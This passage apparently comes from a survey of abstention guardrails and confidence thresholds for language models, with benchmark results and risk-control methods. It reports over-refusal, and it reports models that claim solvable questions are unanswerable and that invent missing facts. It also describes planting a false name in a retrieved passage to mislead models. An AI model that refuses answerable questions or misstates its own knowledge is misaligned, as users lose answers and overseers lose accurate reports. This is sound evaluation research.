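### Moving the threshold to other questions

In the table, the recalibration labels came from the same mix of questions as the test. Moon then fitted the recalibration on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, where many questions concern obscure people and works. At t = 0.75 the guardrail answered 29% of the questions and lost 0.26 points per question, while the "I abstain" line gained 0.02. That loss implies that only about half of the answers shown were right, although the code let through only answers with an estimated probability of being right above 75%.

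In the other direction, the guardrail was too cautious. With PopQA labels, it answered only 11% of TriviaQA questions at t = 0.75 and did about as well as the line. At t = 0.5 it was clearly better than the line, by 0.21 points per question. A threshold set on hard questions therefore withheld correct answers to easier ones, while the reverse let errors through.

Changing the calibration data moves the cut-off but barely changes the ranking of the answers, because the step function never reverses the order of two scores. The remedy is therefore to recalibrate with labels from the questions that users actually ask, and a small number may be enough. For the final OLMo 3 model at t = 0.75, recalibrating on 100 labelled TriviaQA questions lost 0.04 points per question on the full test set, while 200 labels gained 0.02 and 2,540 gained 0.04.

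Avoiding confidence scores doesn't solve the problem. Moon used the TriviaQA labels to choose the best-scoring of three options: the rule with the line, the rule without it, and always abstaining. At t = 0.5, the rule without the line was chosen for 10 of the 12 checkpoints, and the selected options lost an average of 0.12 points per question on PopQA.

### Four phases of evidence on confidence

In a four-phase experiment, Kumaran and colleagues found a close connection between abstention and confidence in GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Moon's results, from smaller models, could suggest that the two have little to do with each other.

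In phase 1 the models had to choose one of four answers, and in phase 2 they could also abstain, as in the GPT-4o test described earlier. The researchers calibrated the phase 1 confidence on 1,000 separate questions. Abstention in phase 2 ranged from 27% for Gemma to 82% for DeepSeek. In all four models, low confidence in phase 1 predicted abstention in phase 2. For GPT-4o, the effect of confidence was about ten times as strong as that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

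Kumaran and colleagues left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Their conclusion therefore covers models that use the option to abstain.

In Phase 3, the intervention on Gemma described earlier, the researchers added a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to the model's activations. This moved the abstention rate between 7.0% and 66.5%, compared with 28% without intervention. They built the direction from 25 questions of each kind, all answered correctly, and added it at a strength of a few per cent of the normal activation.

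They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. The 67% figure deserves caution because their measure of the shift includes part of the decision it is supposed to explain. They calculate the shift as the change in the probability of the best answer minus the change in the probability of the abstention option, and the model abstains when the abstention option has the higher probability.

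The intervention also did not make Gemma much better at choosing which questions to answer. At the high-confidence extreme, Gemma answered 93% of questions and got 53.7% of those right. At the low-confidence extreme, it answered 33.5% and got 59.2% of those right. Moving from the high extreme to the low one withheld about 68% of the wrong answers and 60% of the correct ones, which is only slightly better than withholding answers at random.

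Phase 4 tested stated thresholds from 0% to 100%. The prompt told the model to choose an answer, silently rate its chance of being right, and give the answer only if that rating exceeded the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to output "5", which meant seeking advice from an oracle. Kumaran and colleagues fitted curves that predict abstention from the threshold, phase 1 confidence and difficulty. The table applies these curves to an answer with 80% confidence. A model following the rule would give that answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%.

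| Model | Threshold at which answering and abstaining are equally likely | Abstention at 50% | Abstention at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rule | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 53% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B (reworded prompt) | 54% | 45% | 90% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 34% | 59% |

All three models respond to the threshold, unlike Moon's checkpoints, but none applies it precisely. DeepSeek's balance point is nearly right, but it switches from answering to abstaining so gradually that it would still give four in ten such answers at a threshold of 90%. GPT-4o abstains too often at low thresholds. As Moon points out, it declined 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, even though a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

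GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions it answered rose by only about 1 point for each 10-point increase in the threshold. So even if a model responds to the threshold, setting one doesn't guarantee that level of accuracy.

### An extra option as a trigger

Models sometimes abstain simply because they are given the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models 1,000 logic problems, each asking whether a conclusion was true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, although it was never correct, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

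Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" or "Triangular" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. When asked again without the third option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions on which they had abstained. When asked why they had abstained, they nearly always answered that the question was objectively unanswerable.

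Ling and colleagues conclude that models imitate the surface pattern of abstention and deny knowledge that they have. The results with random words are good evidence that the extra option triggers the behaviour. But before that option was added, the models' accuracy on the problems they later abstained on was 66%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, it knew the answers to about a third of these problems. Average accuracy across all the problems was 79% before the change, so the models abstained more on the problems they found hard.

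The extra option even works as a guardrail. The averages imply that wrong answers fell from about 21% of all questions to 6%, and correct ones from 79% to 59%. Selective risk dropped from 21% to about 9%, whereas abstaining at random would have left it unchanged. The trade is worthwhile only when the error penalty L is above roughly 1.3.

On four sets of ordinary multiple-choice questions, the same option had almost no effect. The models chose "Unknown" for 0.2% to 7.4% of the questions, and accuracy fell by at most about 4 points.

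### No correct option

Multiple-choice questions can also lead models to answer when abstaining is the only correct response. In *Wait, that's not an option*, Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues report that models trained to follow instructions often pick an invalid option when no valid one exists. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* describes a medical test that replaces the correct answer with "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the test hid the question. Naming the abstention reply had a strong effect on Moon's short-answer questions, but it was not enough on this test.

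Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, combined this set-up with a stated penalty. They removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and awarded 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an invalid choice. To rule out ignorance, they looked at the questions a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original test. The table gives the percentage of replies to those questions that picked an invalid option. The prompts for the first three columns include an instruction to abstain when no listed option is valid, and the prompt for the last column states only the points.

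| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 2 | Penalty 1, points only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 31.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.1 | 12.8 | 13.2 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.8 | 27.6 | 26.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 75.7 |

The size of the penalty made almost no difference. Telling the model exactly which situation called for abstention cut invalid choices by between a third and 70%. A general instruction about uncertainty was less reliable, and raised GPT-4.1-mini's rate of invalid choices from 41% to 48%. Specific instructions therefore seem to work better than general ones.

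However, these penalties only weakly test whether models follow thresholds. With 4 points for a correct answer, they correspond to thresholds of only 11%, 20% and 33%. At all three, a model should abstain if it notices that the correct answer is missing, and should choose a wrong option if it is fairly sure of it. So Kim and Jung's results mainly concern whether models notice that no option is valid.

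### Size, wording and task

Model size, or the better training that usually comes with it, probably explains part of the disagreement. Moon gave the final versions of the four small models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a revised selection of SimpleQA questions, using the rule wording that Kalai and colleagues had used for frontier models. The frontier models abstained more when t rose from 0.75 to 0.9, but the small models' abstention changed by between −3.0 and +1.5 points, with no detectable increase in any of them.

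Among the models Moon tested, which had up to 32 billion parameters, size helped only with the easier part of the task. In three families, the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability, but its abstention rate on ordinary questions stayed flat across thresholds. OLMo 2 32B still scored 0.33 points per question at t = 0.75 without the "I abstain" line, compared with 0 for always abstaining. A model can evidently score well under a stated rule by declining suitable questions, without adjusting to the threshold.

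The evidence for wording is stronger, because Kumaran and colleagues changed the wording while keeping the model and the questions the same. Gemma 3 27B did not respond significantly to the threshold under the prompt written for GPT-4o, but responded strongly under a paraphrase. They chose the paraphrase that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so the result shows what Gemma can do with a favourable prompt rather than what an operator should expect from a first attempt. Moon varied the threshold under only one wording of the rule, with and without the extra line, so the same small models might respond to a better prompt.

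Wording may also explain why frontier models reacted to the threshold in the SimpleQA experiment but hardly at all in RiskEval. RiskEval gives only the points, so the model has to work out the threshold, while the SimpleQA prompt states it. Kumaran and colleagues also tell the model to rate its confidence before comparing it with the threshold. GPT-4o fits this pattern. Its abstention rose only modestly when Mohamadi and colleagues raised a stated penalty, but it responded much more to the explicit thresholds of Kumaran and colleagues. The questions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

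The task mainly affects whether models take up the offer to abstain. Offering abstention as an extra reply had a large effect on short-answer and true-or-false questions, but little on ordinary multiple-choice questions. Kumaran and colleagues got high abstention rates on multiple-choice questions in phase 2, but their prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer and advice that it is "better to be safe than sorry". An abstention rate measured with one prompt and question format therefore poorly predicts the rate with another, even for the same model and threshold.

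## Blocking answers that are unstable or lack evidence

Most of the confidence scores covered so far come from the answering model alone, so they can all miss an error the model repeats every time. A guardrail can also compare the answer with the text supplied with the question. Hintsanen's composite guardrail does this. It combines an instruction to abstain with a gate, which is code outside the model that blocks answers with too little support.

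The classification error Hintsanen describes is treating an answer that rests only on the model's training as if it were backed by evidence, such as a retrieved passage or an explicit calculation. The gate doesn't use the model's own judgement, because that judgement is part of what fails.

### The support score

The gate uses three numbers between 0 and 1:

- A is agreement, the share of three sampled answers that match the majority.
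- P is stability, the word overlap between the answers to the original question and to a rephrased version.
- C is coverage, the share of the answer's content words that appear in the supplied text. It is 0 if there is no text.

The support deficit is

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3,

and the gate blocks the answer if S exceeds 0.55. An answer therefore passes if A + P + C is at least 1.35.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the supplied text gives the year 1932. All three answers say 1932 (A = 1), the rephrased question gets a similar reply (P = 0.8), and nearly all the words come from the text (C = 0.9). S is then 1 − 2.7/3 = 0.10, and the gate shows the answer. Now suppose the text describes the bridge but gives no date. Two answers say 1932 and one says 1935, so A is 0.67. With P = 0.4 and C = 0.2, S is 1 − 1.27/3 = 0.58, and the gate blocks the answer.

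If one source says 1932 and another says 1935, the model may pick the first and repeat it. A, P and C can then be as high as in the first case, so the gate shows the answer.

The gate doesn't strictly require evidence either. An answer that the model repeats word for word has A = 1 and P = 1, which gives S = 0.33 even when C is 0. Word overlap is also a crude test of support. If the text contains "The council rejected the plan" and the answer is "The council approved the plan", two of the three content words match and C is 0.67, although the answer contradicts the text.

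### Fifty questions with five kinds of evidence

Hintsanen tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on 50 questions, ten for each of five situations:

- The text contains the answer.
- The text is empty or lacks the answer.
- Two sources contradict each other.
- The text is on the right topic but lacks the answer.
- The question is unanswerable and the prompt demands a confident reply.

The system should answer only the first ten questions. Accuracy counts both correct answers and correct abstentions, so a system that always abstained would score 80%. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the hallucination rate.

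| Guardrail | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50%, 50% | 62%, 38% | 70%, 30% |
| Instruction only | 94%, 6% | 98%, 0% | 98%, 0% |
| Gate only | 76%, 24% | 80%, 20% | 82%, 18% |
| Both | 96%, 4% | 98%, 0% | 98%, 0% |

The gate alone did about as well as constant abstention. With GPT-4o-mini, it stopped 9 of 19 hallucinations, and 7 of the 10 it missed involved conflicting sources. GPT-4o answered 70% of the conflicting-source questions despite the gate. On these questions, A was at least 0.67, P at least 0.46 and C at least 0.26. Even an answer with all three minimum values would have S = 0.54 and pass.

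Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both the instruction and the gate. The results for the two GPT-4o models don't support this, because the instruction alone did exactly as well as the combination. For GPT-3.5-turbo, adding the gate reduced hallucinations from three to two. Hintsanen says the gate would have no value if a larger replication found no improvement over the instruction alone.

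The gate's advantage over the instruction is on answerable questions. For both GPT-4o models, the instruction led to a refusal on one of the ten, while the gate blocked none. The difference is only one question, and zero refusals out of ten is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as about 26%.

If the difference is real, it could matter in ordinary use, where most questions probably have answers. Suppose 90 of 100 questions are answerable and GPT-4o-mini behaves as it did in the test. With the instruction, it gives 81 correct answers and no wrong ones, for 81 points. With the gate, it gives 90 correct answers but also answers a quarter of the ten unanswerable questions, for 90 − 2.5L points, where L is the penalty for each wrong answer. The gate therefore scores higher as long as L is below 3.6. On the test's own mix of questions, the instruction scores higher at any penalty above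 0.1.

### Why false refusals add up

The combination blocks an answer if the instructed model abstains or if S exceeds 0.55, so an error in either check is enough to block a correct answer.

If the two checks wrongly refuse shares a and b of the correct answers, and their mistakes are independent, the combination refuses

a + b − ab.

If two checks independently refuse 10% and 15% of correct answers, together they refuse 23.5%. The combined rate would be 25% if they never refused the same correct answer, and 15% if the second check refused every correct answer that the first did. In Hintsanen's test, the gate added nothing to this rate, so the combination kept the instruction's 10%. A wrong answer gets through only if both checks miss it, so two independent checks that miss 20% and 25% of errors would together miss 5%.

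Hintsanen suggests letting the gate overrule the instruction when S is very low. This could recover some correct answers, but a model that confidently picks one side of a conflict can also have a very low S, so some of the errors the instruction had stopped might return.

The combination also requires many model calls per question. Hintsanen puts the number at about 22, although the listed steps add up to only seven.

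### A test with nothing to answer

A second test asked 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions, without supplying any text, and counted only abstention as correct. With the instruction alone, both GPT-4o models abstained on all 100 questions, but GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on only 62. The gate abstained on 98% to 100% of the questions for all three models, which Hintsanen describes as a floor that doesn't depend on the model's ability.

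The test had no answerable questions, so it could not measure false refusals. A program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The test also counted every answer as a hallucination, including correct ones.

The gate's arithmetic may explain most of the result. Without text, C is 0, so an answer passes only if A + P is at least 1.35. If the three answers all differ, A is 0.33 and no value of P is high enough. If two agree, P must be at least 0.68, and if all three agree, at least 0.35. Free-form answers vary in wording, so many will fail whether or not the model has learned the facts. The test shows that the gate makes the model abstain when there is no text, but it can't show that the gate detects when the model lacks the facts.

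Hintsanen presents the study as a proof of concept and acknowledges several limits. The questions are few and handmade, all three models come from OpenAI, and the three signals have equal weights. The threshold of 0.55 was fixed rather than fitted to labelled data. The agreement signal also needs randomness, because a model that always generates the same text has A = 1. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so larger and newer tests are a better guide to how well an instruction works today.

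### Flawed documents and missing facts

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) started with 200 answerable questions, half with a single document and half with several. Language models then introduced six kinds of flaw, including contradictions, missing facts, ambiguity and false premises. Each flaw came in three strengths, and a model should still answer when the flaw is at its mildest. This produced about 3,100 test cases for more than 30 models.

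The models had to either answer or refuse with a code for the reason. With one document, Claude 4 Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With several documents, it fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 was best at 47.4%. These figures understate how often the models withheld an answer, because a refusal with the wrong code counts as a failure.

On single documents, GPT-4o missed 4.3% of the necessary refusals but refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered. Those questions contained mild flaws, so the rate would probably be lower with clean documents. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals generally refused more questions they should have answered (a correlation of −0.78). Much of the variation between models therefore seems to reflect how cautious they are rather than how well they detect flaws.

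Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning raised its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. A threshold on stated confidence would not have helped much either, since the models gave the highest possible confidence in more than 73% of cases while only 40% to 69% of their responses were right.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of reasons to abstain in *AbstentionBench*, which has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a user asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg/kg but doesn't state the dog's weight. They tested 20 models, the newest from early 2025. Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect on abstention.

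Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on maths and science questions with key information removed. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt during their reasoning.

A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, which supports Hintsanen's finding that a plain instruction produces much of the benefit. Kirichenko and colleagues report no significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. But precision depends on how many questions are unanswerable, so it doesn't give the false refusal rate an operator would see.

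### Newer models with search

Many products search a document collection and add the passages they find to the prompt. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested 27 models this way in *DeclineCraft*, using questions about the game Minecraft. The collection ended in March 2025. It contained the answers to 700 questions, and the answers to another 300 concerned things added to the game's wiki after that date.

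On the unanswerable questions, the models responded that they lacked the information 17.1% of the time without search and 56.4% with one search. When they could request up to two more searches, the rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The table gives results for five models, with optional thinking turned off.

| Model | Admits lacking the answer, one search | Same, up to three searches | Answerable questions attempted, one search | Accuracy of those attempts |
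|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7% | 84.0% | 78.7% | 72.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3% | 76.0% | 95.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.3% | 66.7% | 95.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 52.7% | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 36.0% | 19.7% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most cautious but declines a fifth of the answerable questions. Gemma 4 is nearly as good at abstaining when it doesn't know the answer and declines far fewer answerable questions, so the models differ in more than caution. Further searches hurt GPT-5 mini the most, and they can turn up passages that look relevant but aren't. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about the game's Sulfur Cubes, then searched again and answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

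Some models denied that the new item, copper horse armour, existed. Qwen3 32B replied that it was not a recognised item and would provide 0 armour points. Thakur and colleagues count such replies as failures, because a fact's absence from old documents doesn't make it false. Without this rule, the Qwen3.5 models would look much better at abstaining.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 889 unanswerable questions, each with its flaw hidden in a chain of two to five reasoning steps. The prompt didn't mention abstaining. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason on 42.9% of questions when it could search. Search reduced this rate for the other nine models, for example from 39.6% to 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 28.5% to 25.2% for GPT-5.4.

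GPT-5.4 correctly declined 38.5% of questions when the flaw was in the last step, but only 7.8% when the flaw was in the middle and the model could continue with later steps. Across models, 85% to 98% of refusals gave the right reason, so the main difficulty was refusing at all. The models were tested without a guardrail, and the results don't measure false refusals.

A high abstention rate does not prove that a model detects when the correct answer is missing. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of multiple-choice science questions that included the correct option, while ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never did. Removing the correct option raised Astra's abstention rate by only 11.1 percentage points, which was still the largest increase among eight models.

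### Supported by the document, or true

An evidence check tests whether the documents support an answer, so a false answer passes if an incorrect document supports it. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this by changing the answer in a genuine passage. One passage identified Tami Lynn as the singer of a song, and the altered version named Anne Archer. The other four passages in the prompt didn't contain the answer, so nothing contradicted the false name.

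Three open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were instructed to abstain if the passages lacked enough information. When no passage contained the answer, they answered at most 1% of the questions. With the altered passage, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The models were following the instruction, since the passages contained enough information to answer, but that information was false. Hintsanen's gate would probably also let many of these answers through, because the planted name appears in the text and raises C.

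Setiawan then added two checks against the model's memory. In both, the model answers the question again without any passages. The conflict check blocks the original answer if the two answers differ and the model is reasonably confident in the second. The entailment check instead uses a small language model to test whether any passage contradicts the second answer. The last column covers questions that the model answered correctly from good passages under the instruction alone, so its first entry is zero by definition.

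| Guardrail | Questions answered, altered passage | Questions answered, good passages | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Instruction with step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Instruction or conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Instruction or entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The memory checks stop about two thirds of the answers based on altered passages, but refusing whenever either a memory check or the instruction calls for it adds many false refusals. When the passages are good, the entailment check withholds about 31% of all answers and 31% of the correct ones, so it is no better than withholding answers at random. Memory is a poor standard for these models because, without passages, they correctly answered only 12% of the questions in the altered-passage test. Setiawan offers the checks as diagnostic baselines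 and doesn't recommend deploying them.

An answer can also be correct without support in the documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, by Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), includes 18 questions whose answers are absent from the system's documents. Any answer to these questions receives the full error penalty, even if it is correct, because it shows that the model drew on its memory. This rule makes sense for an assistant that must quote a company's current policy. For a general assistant, withholding a correct but unsupported answer would be a false refusal. An operator therefore has to decide whether the penalty L applies to all unsupported answers or only to wrong ones before counting false refusals.

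When documents conflict, a model can point out the contradiction instead of answering or abstaining. *LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) accepts such a reply, which gives the user more information than "I don't know". Hintsanen proposes checking the sources for contradictions independently of the model's answer. This check could have caught the bridge example, but it would not catch the Anne Archer passage, because no other passage contradicts it. Setiawan suggests a second, independent search for that case but leaves it to future work.

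## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee on errors

Hintsanen's gate uses a fixed cut-off of 0.55, so an operator can't know in advance how many errors it will let through. An operator with labelled answers from the unchanged model can instead choose the lowest cut-off that keeps errors below a set limit. A lucky sample can make a poor cut-off look safe, so methods with a statistical guarantee add a margin that shrinks with more labels.

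### Two error rates

A guarantee can limit the overall error rate, which is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, or it can limit selective risk, the share of shown answers that are wrong. The two are related by

overall error rate = coverage × selective risk.

The earlier guardrail showed 50 of 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, so its overall error rate was 5% and its selective risk was 10%. A user who reads an answer cares about selective risk, but the overall error rate is easier to control because even random abstention lowers it. A system that answers 5% of questions and gets them all wrong still meets a 5% limit on overall errors.

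*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) reports both rates for a prompting method called Chain-of-Self-Questioning (CoSQ). The model lists the facts it needs to answer a question and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the average rating reaches a cut-off, a further call produces the answer; otherwise the system abstains. Şenol tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Şenol also tested five of them on 300 short-answer questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

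| Questions and method | Coverage | Overall error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, always answering | 100% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| TruthfulQA, CoSQ at 0.5 | 94.5% | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| TruthfulQA, CoSQ at 0.9 | 87.6% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Natural Questions, always answering | 100% | 41.2% | 41.2% |
| Natural Questions, CoSQ at 0.9 | 83.0% | 27.4% | 33.0% |

At a cut-off of 0.9, CoSQ lowered the overall error rate on TruthfulQA by 32%, which is Şenol's headline result. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, fell by only 21%, and the rest of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. On average, 69% of the abstentions were on questions that the same model got right with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so abstaining is worthwhile only when the error penalty L is above about 2.

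CoSQ sets its cut-off without labels and has no statistical guarantee on its errors. A cut-off of 0.9 gave a selective risk of 10% on one set of questions and 33% on the other.

### The conformal method

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, introduced a way to limit the overall error rate. It belongs to conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive guarantees from labelled examples without assuming a particular distribution of the data. The procedure is short:

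1. Choose a limit α for the overall error rate.
2. Run the model on n labelled questions, and record each answer's confidence score and whether it is right.
3. For each possible cut-off, count W, the number of wrong answers that the guardrail would show.
4. Use the lowest cut-off for which (W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 labelled questions and an error limit of 5%, the number of errors W can be at most 49, because (W + 1)/(999 + 1) must not exceed 0.05. The formula comes from *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), and the 1 added to W counts the next, unlabelled question as an error.

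The guarantee holds if the next question comes from the same source as the labelled ones, because it is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1 questions. If all n + 1 labels were known, one could pick the lowest cut-off that gives at most α(n + 1) errors, and the chance that the next question was one of those errors would be at most α. Because the next question's label is unknown, the formula counts it as an error, so the resulting cut-off is never lower than the one picked with every label known. A higher cut-off can't add errors, so the chance of an error is still at most α.

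The formula also sets a minimum number of labels. Even with W = 0, n must be at least 19 to meet a 5% limit. With 10 or 15 labels, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' guardrail withheld every answer, as it should.

The guarantee holds on average over the labelled samples an operator might draw, so a particular sample can still produce a cut-off that lets through too many errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also tested versions that hold with 95% probability for the sample actually drawn.

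The experiments used Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. One confidence score was the match count, which is how many of ten extra sampled answers the model judged equivalent to its original answer. A finer version estimated this count from token probabilities, and a third score was the log-probability of the answer. The table gives results for the largest labelled samples, 3,200 for Temporal Sequences and 800 for TriviaQA. Selective risk is calculated from the averages in the other columns.

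| Questions and score | Limit on overall errors | Overall error rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences, match count | 5% | 1.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Temporal Sequences, estimated count | 5% | 3.5% | 67% | 5% |
| Temporal Sequences, log-probability | 5% | 3.8% | 39% | 10% |
| TriviaQA, match count | 10% | 0% | 0% | none shown |
| TriviaQA, estimated count | 10% | 7.1% | 35% | 20% |
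| TriviaQA, log-probability | 10% | 6.2% | 46% | 14% |
| TriviaQA, estimated count | 20% | 14.2% | 89% | 16% |

The overall error rate stayed below the limit in every row. But on TriviaQA with the estimated count, tightening the limit from 20% to 10% raised selective risk, the share of shown answers that were wrong, from 16% to 20%. Withholding more answers at random would have left it at about 16%.

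The match count withheld every answer at the 10% limit. This implies that even when all ten samples had to agree, more than about 10% of all questions still got a wrong answer, because Gemini Pro repeated its mistakes.

### A confidence bound on selective risk

The conformal formula assumes that the error measure never increases as the cut-off rises, but selective risk can increase. If a guardrail shows ten answers, one of them wrong, and a higher cut-off removes a correct one, selective risk rises from 10% to about 11%. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that when a measure can rise and fall like this, the formula can let it exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount.

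*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) presents CIC, a method that uses a confidence interval to limit selective risk, the error rate among answers that pass the confidence cut-off. For each candidate cut-off, CIC counts the labelled answers that pass and the errors among them, then computes an upper bound on the true error rate. It uses the lowest cut-off whose bound is within the limit, or reports that none exists.

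Suppose 300 labelled answers pass a cut-off and 12 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 4%, but the true rate could be higher. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the rate r at which 12 or fewer errors would occur only 5% of the time:

P(at most 12 errors in 300 answers, if the true rate is r) = 0.05.

This gives r ≈ 6.4%, so the cut-off meets a limit of 7% but not one of 5%. A simpler formula, the Hoeffding bound, gives 11.1% for the same counts. More labels narrow the margin. For example, 120 errors in 3,000 accepted answers would give a Clopper–Pearson bound of about 4.6%. Even if the model makes no mistakes, certifying a 5% limit takes at least 59 labelled accepted answers, and certifying a 1% limit takes at least 299.

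These bounds are valid for one cut-off chosen in advance. If an operator tries 20, there are 20 chances for an unsafe cut-off to pass by luck. The standard correction divides the permitted failure probability δ by the number of candidates K. With δ = 0.05 and K = 20, each cut-off must pass at 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The bound for 12 errors in 300 then rises from 6.4% to about 8.3%, so the cut-off no longer meets a 7% limit.

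Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, avoids dividing δ among the cut-offs by testing them in a fixed order. The scan starts with the highest cut-off, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can select an unsafe cut-off only if the first unsafe one it reaches passes the test, which happens with probability at most δ. However, the highest cut-offs have the fewest accepted answers, so a single error there can end the search. Kotte therefore skips cut-offs with fewer than 20 accepted answers.

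Dong and Shinnou prove their guarantee for a list of cut-offs fixed in advance, each tested at δ/K. In their experiments, however, they try every score in the labelled sample as a cut-off, each at the full δ. They call this fixed-sequence testing, but that method stops at the first failure and their algorithm continues, so the proof doesn't cover the experimental results.

They tested seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. They split each dataset at random 100 times, each time using half to set the cut-off and half to test it. The table gives results on CommonsenseQA with the Clopper–Pearson bound. Coverage appears to be averaged over only the splits in which the method found a cut-off.

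| Model | Wrong without guardrail | Selective risk, 5% limit | Coverage, 5% limit | Splits with no cut-off, 5% limit | Selective risk, 10% limit | Coverage, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17% | 4.4% | 66% | 0 | 9.2% | 87% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18% | 4.3% | 66% | 0 | 9.2% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 4.1% | 39% | 0 | 9.0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24% | 4.0% | 18% | 34 | 9.0% | 62% |
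| Vicuna-13B | 35% | 5.5% | 4% | 86 | 7.1% | 13% |

For most models, the average error is just below the limit, and coverage is high when the model is already accurate. But the guarantee is about how often a labelled sample leads to an unsafe cut-off, which an average doesn't measure. For Qwen2.5-14B at the 10% limit, selective risk had a standard deviation of 0.7 points across splits. If the variation is roughly normal, about one split in eight exceeded the limit, although some of the variation is noise in the test half.

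A different weakness appears with Vicuna-13B, where selective risk averaged 5.5% across the 14 splits that produced a cut-off at the 5% limit. A run that finds no cut-off counts as a success under the guarantee, so most of the few cut-offs that are found can be unsafe without violating it. An operator who finds a cut-off only after many failed attempts therefore has reason to distrust it.

### Conformal methods for selective risk

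Some recent work adapts the conformal approach to selective risk. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, adds a penalty for instability. If removing one labelled example moves the cut-off past at most K answers, the limit on selective risk becomes

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K]/(n + 1),

where E[K] is the average of K. With α = 10%, 999 labels and an average K of 20, the guarantee is 13.6% instead of 10%. K should be small when the score ranks answers well, but the operator has to estimate it.

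Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC), an earlier 2026 method, was presented as meeting the limit without such a penalty. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as LEC, disproved this with an exact counterexample. With 25 labels and a 20% limit, LEC's selective risk is 20.8%.

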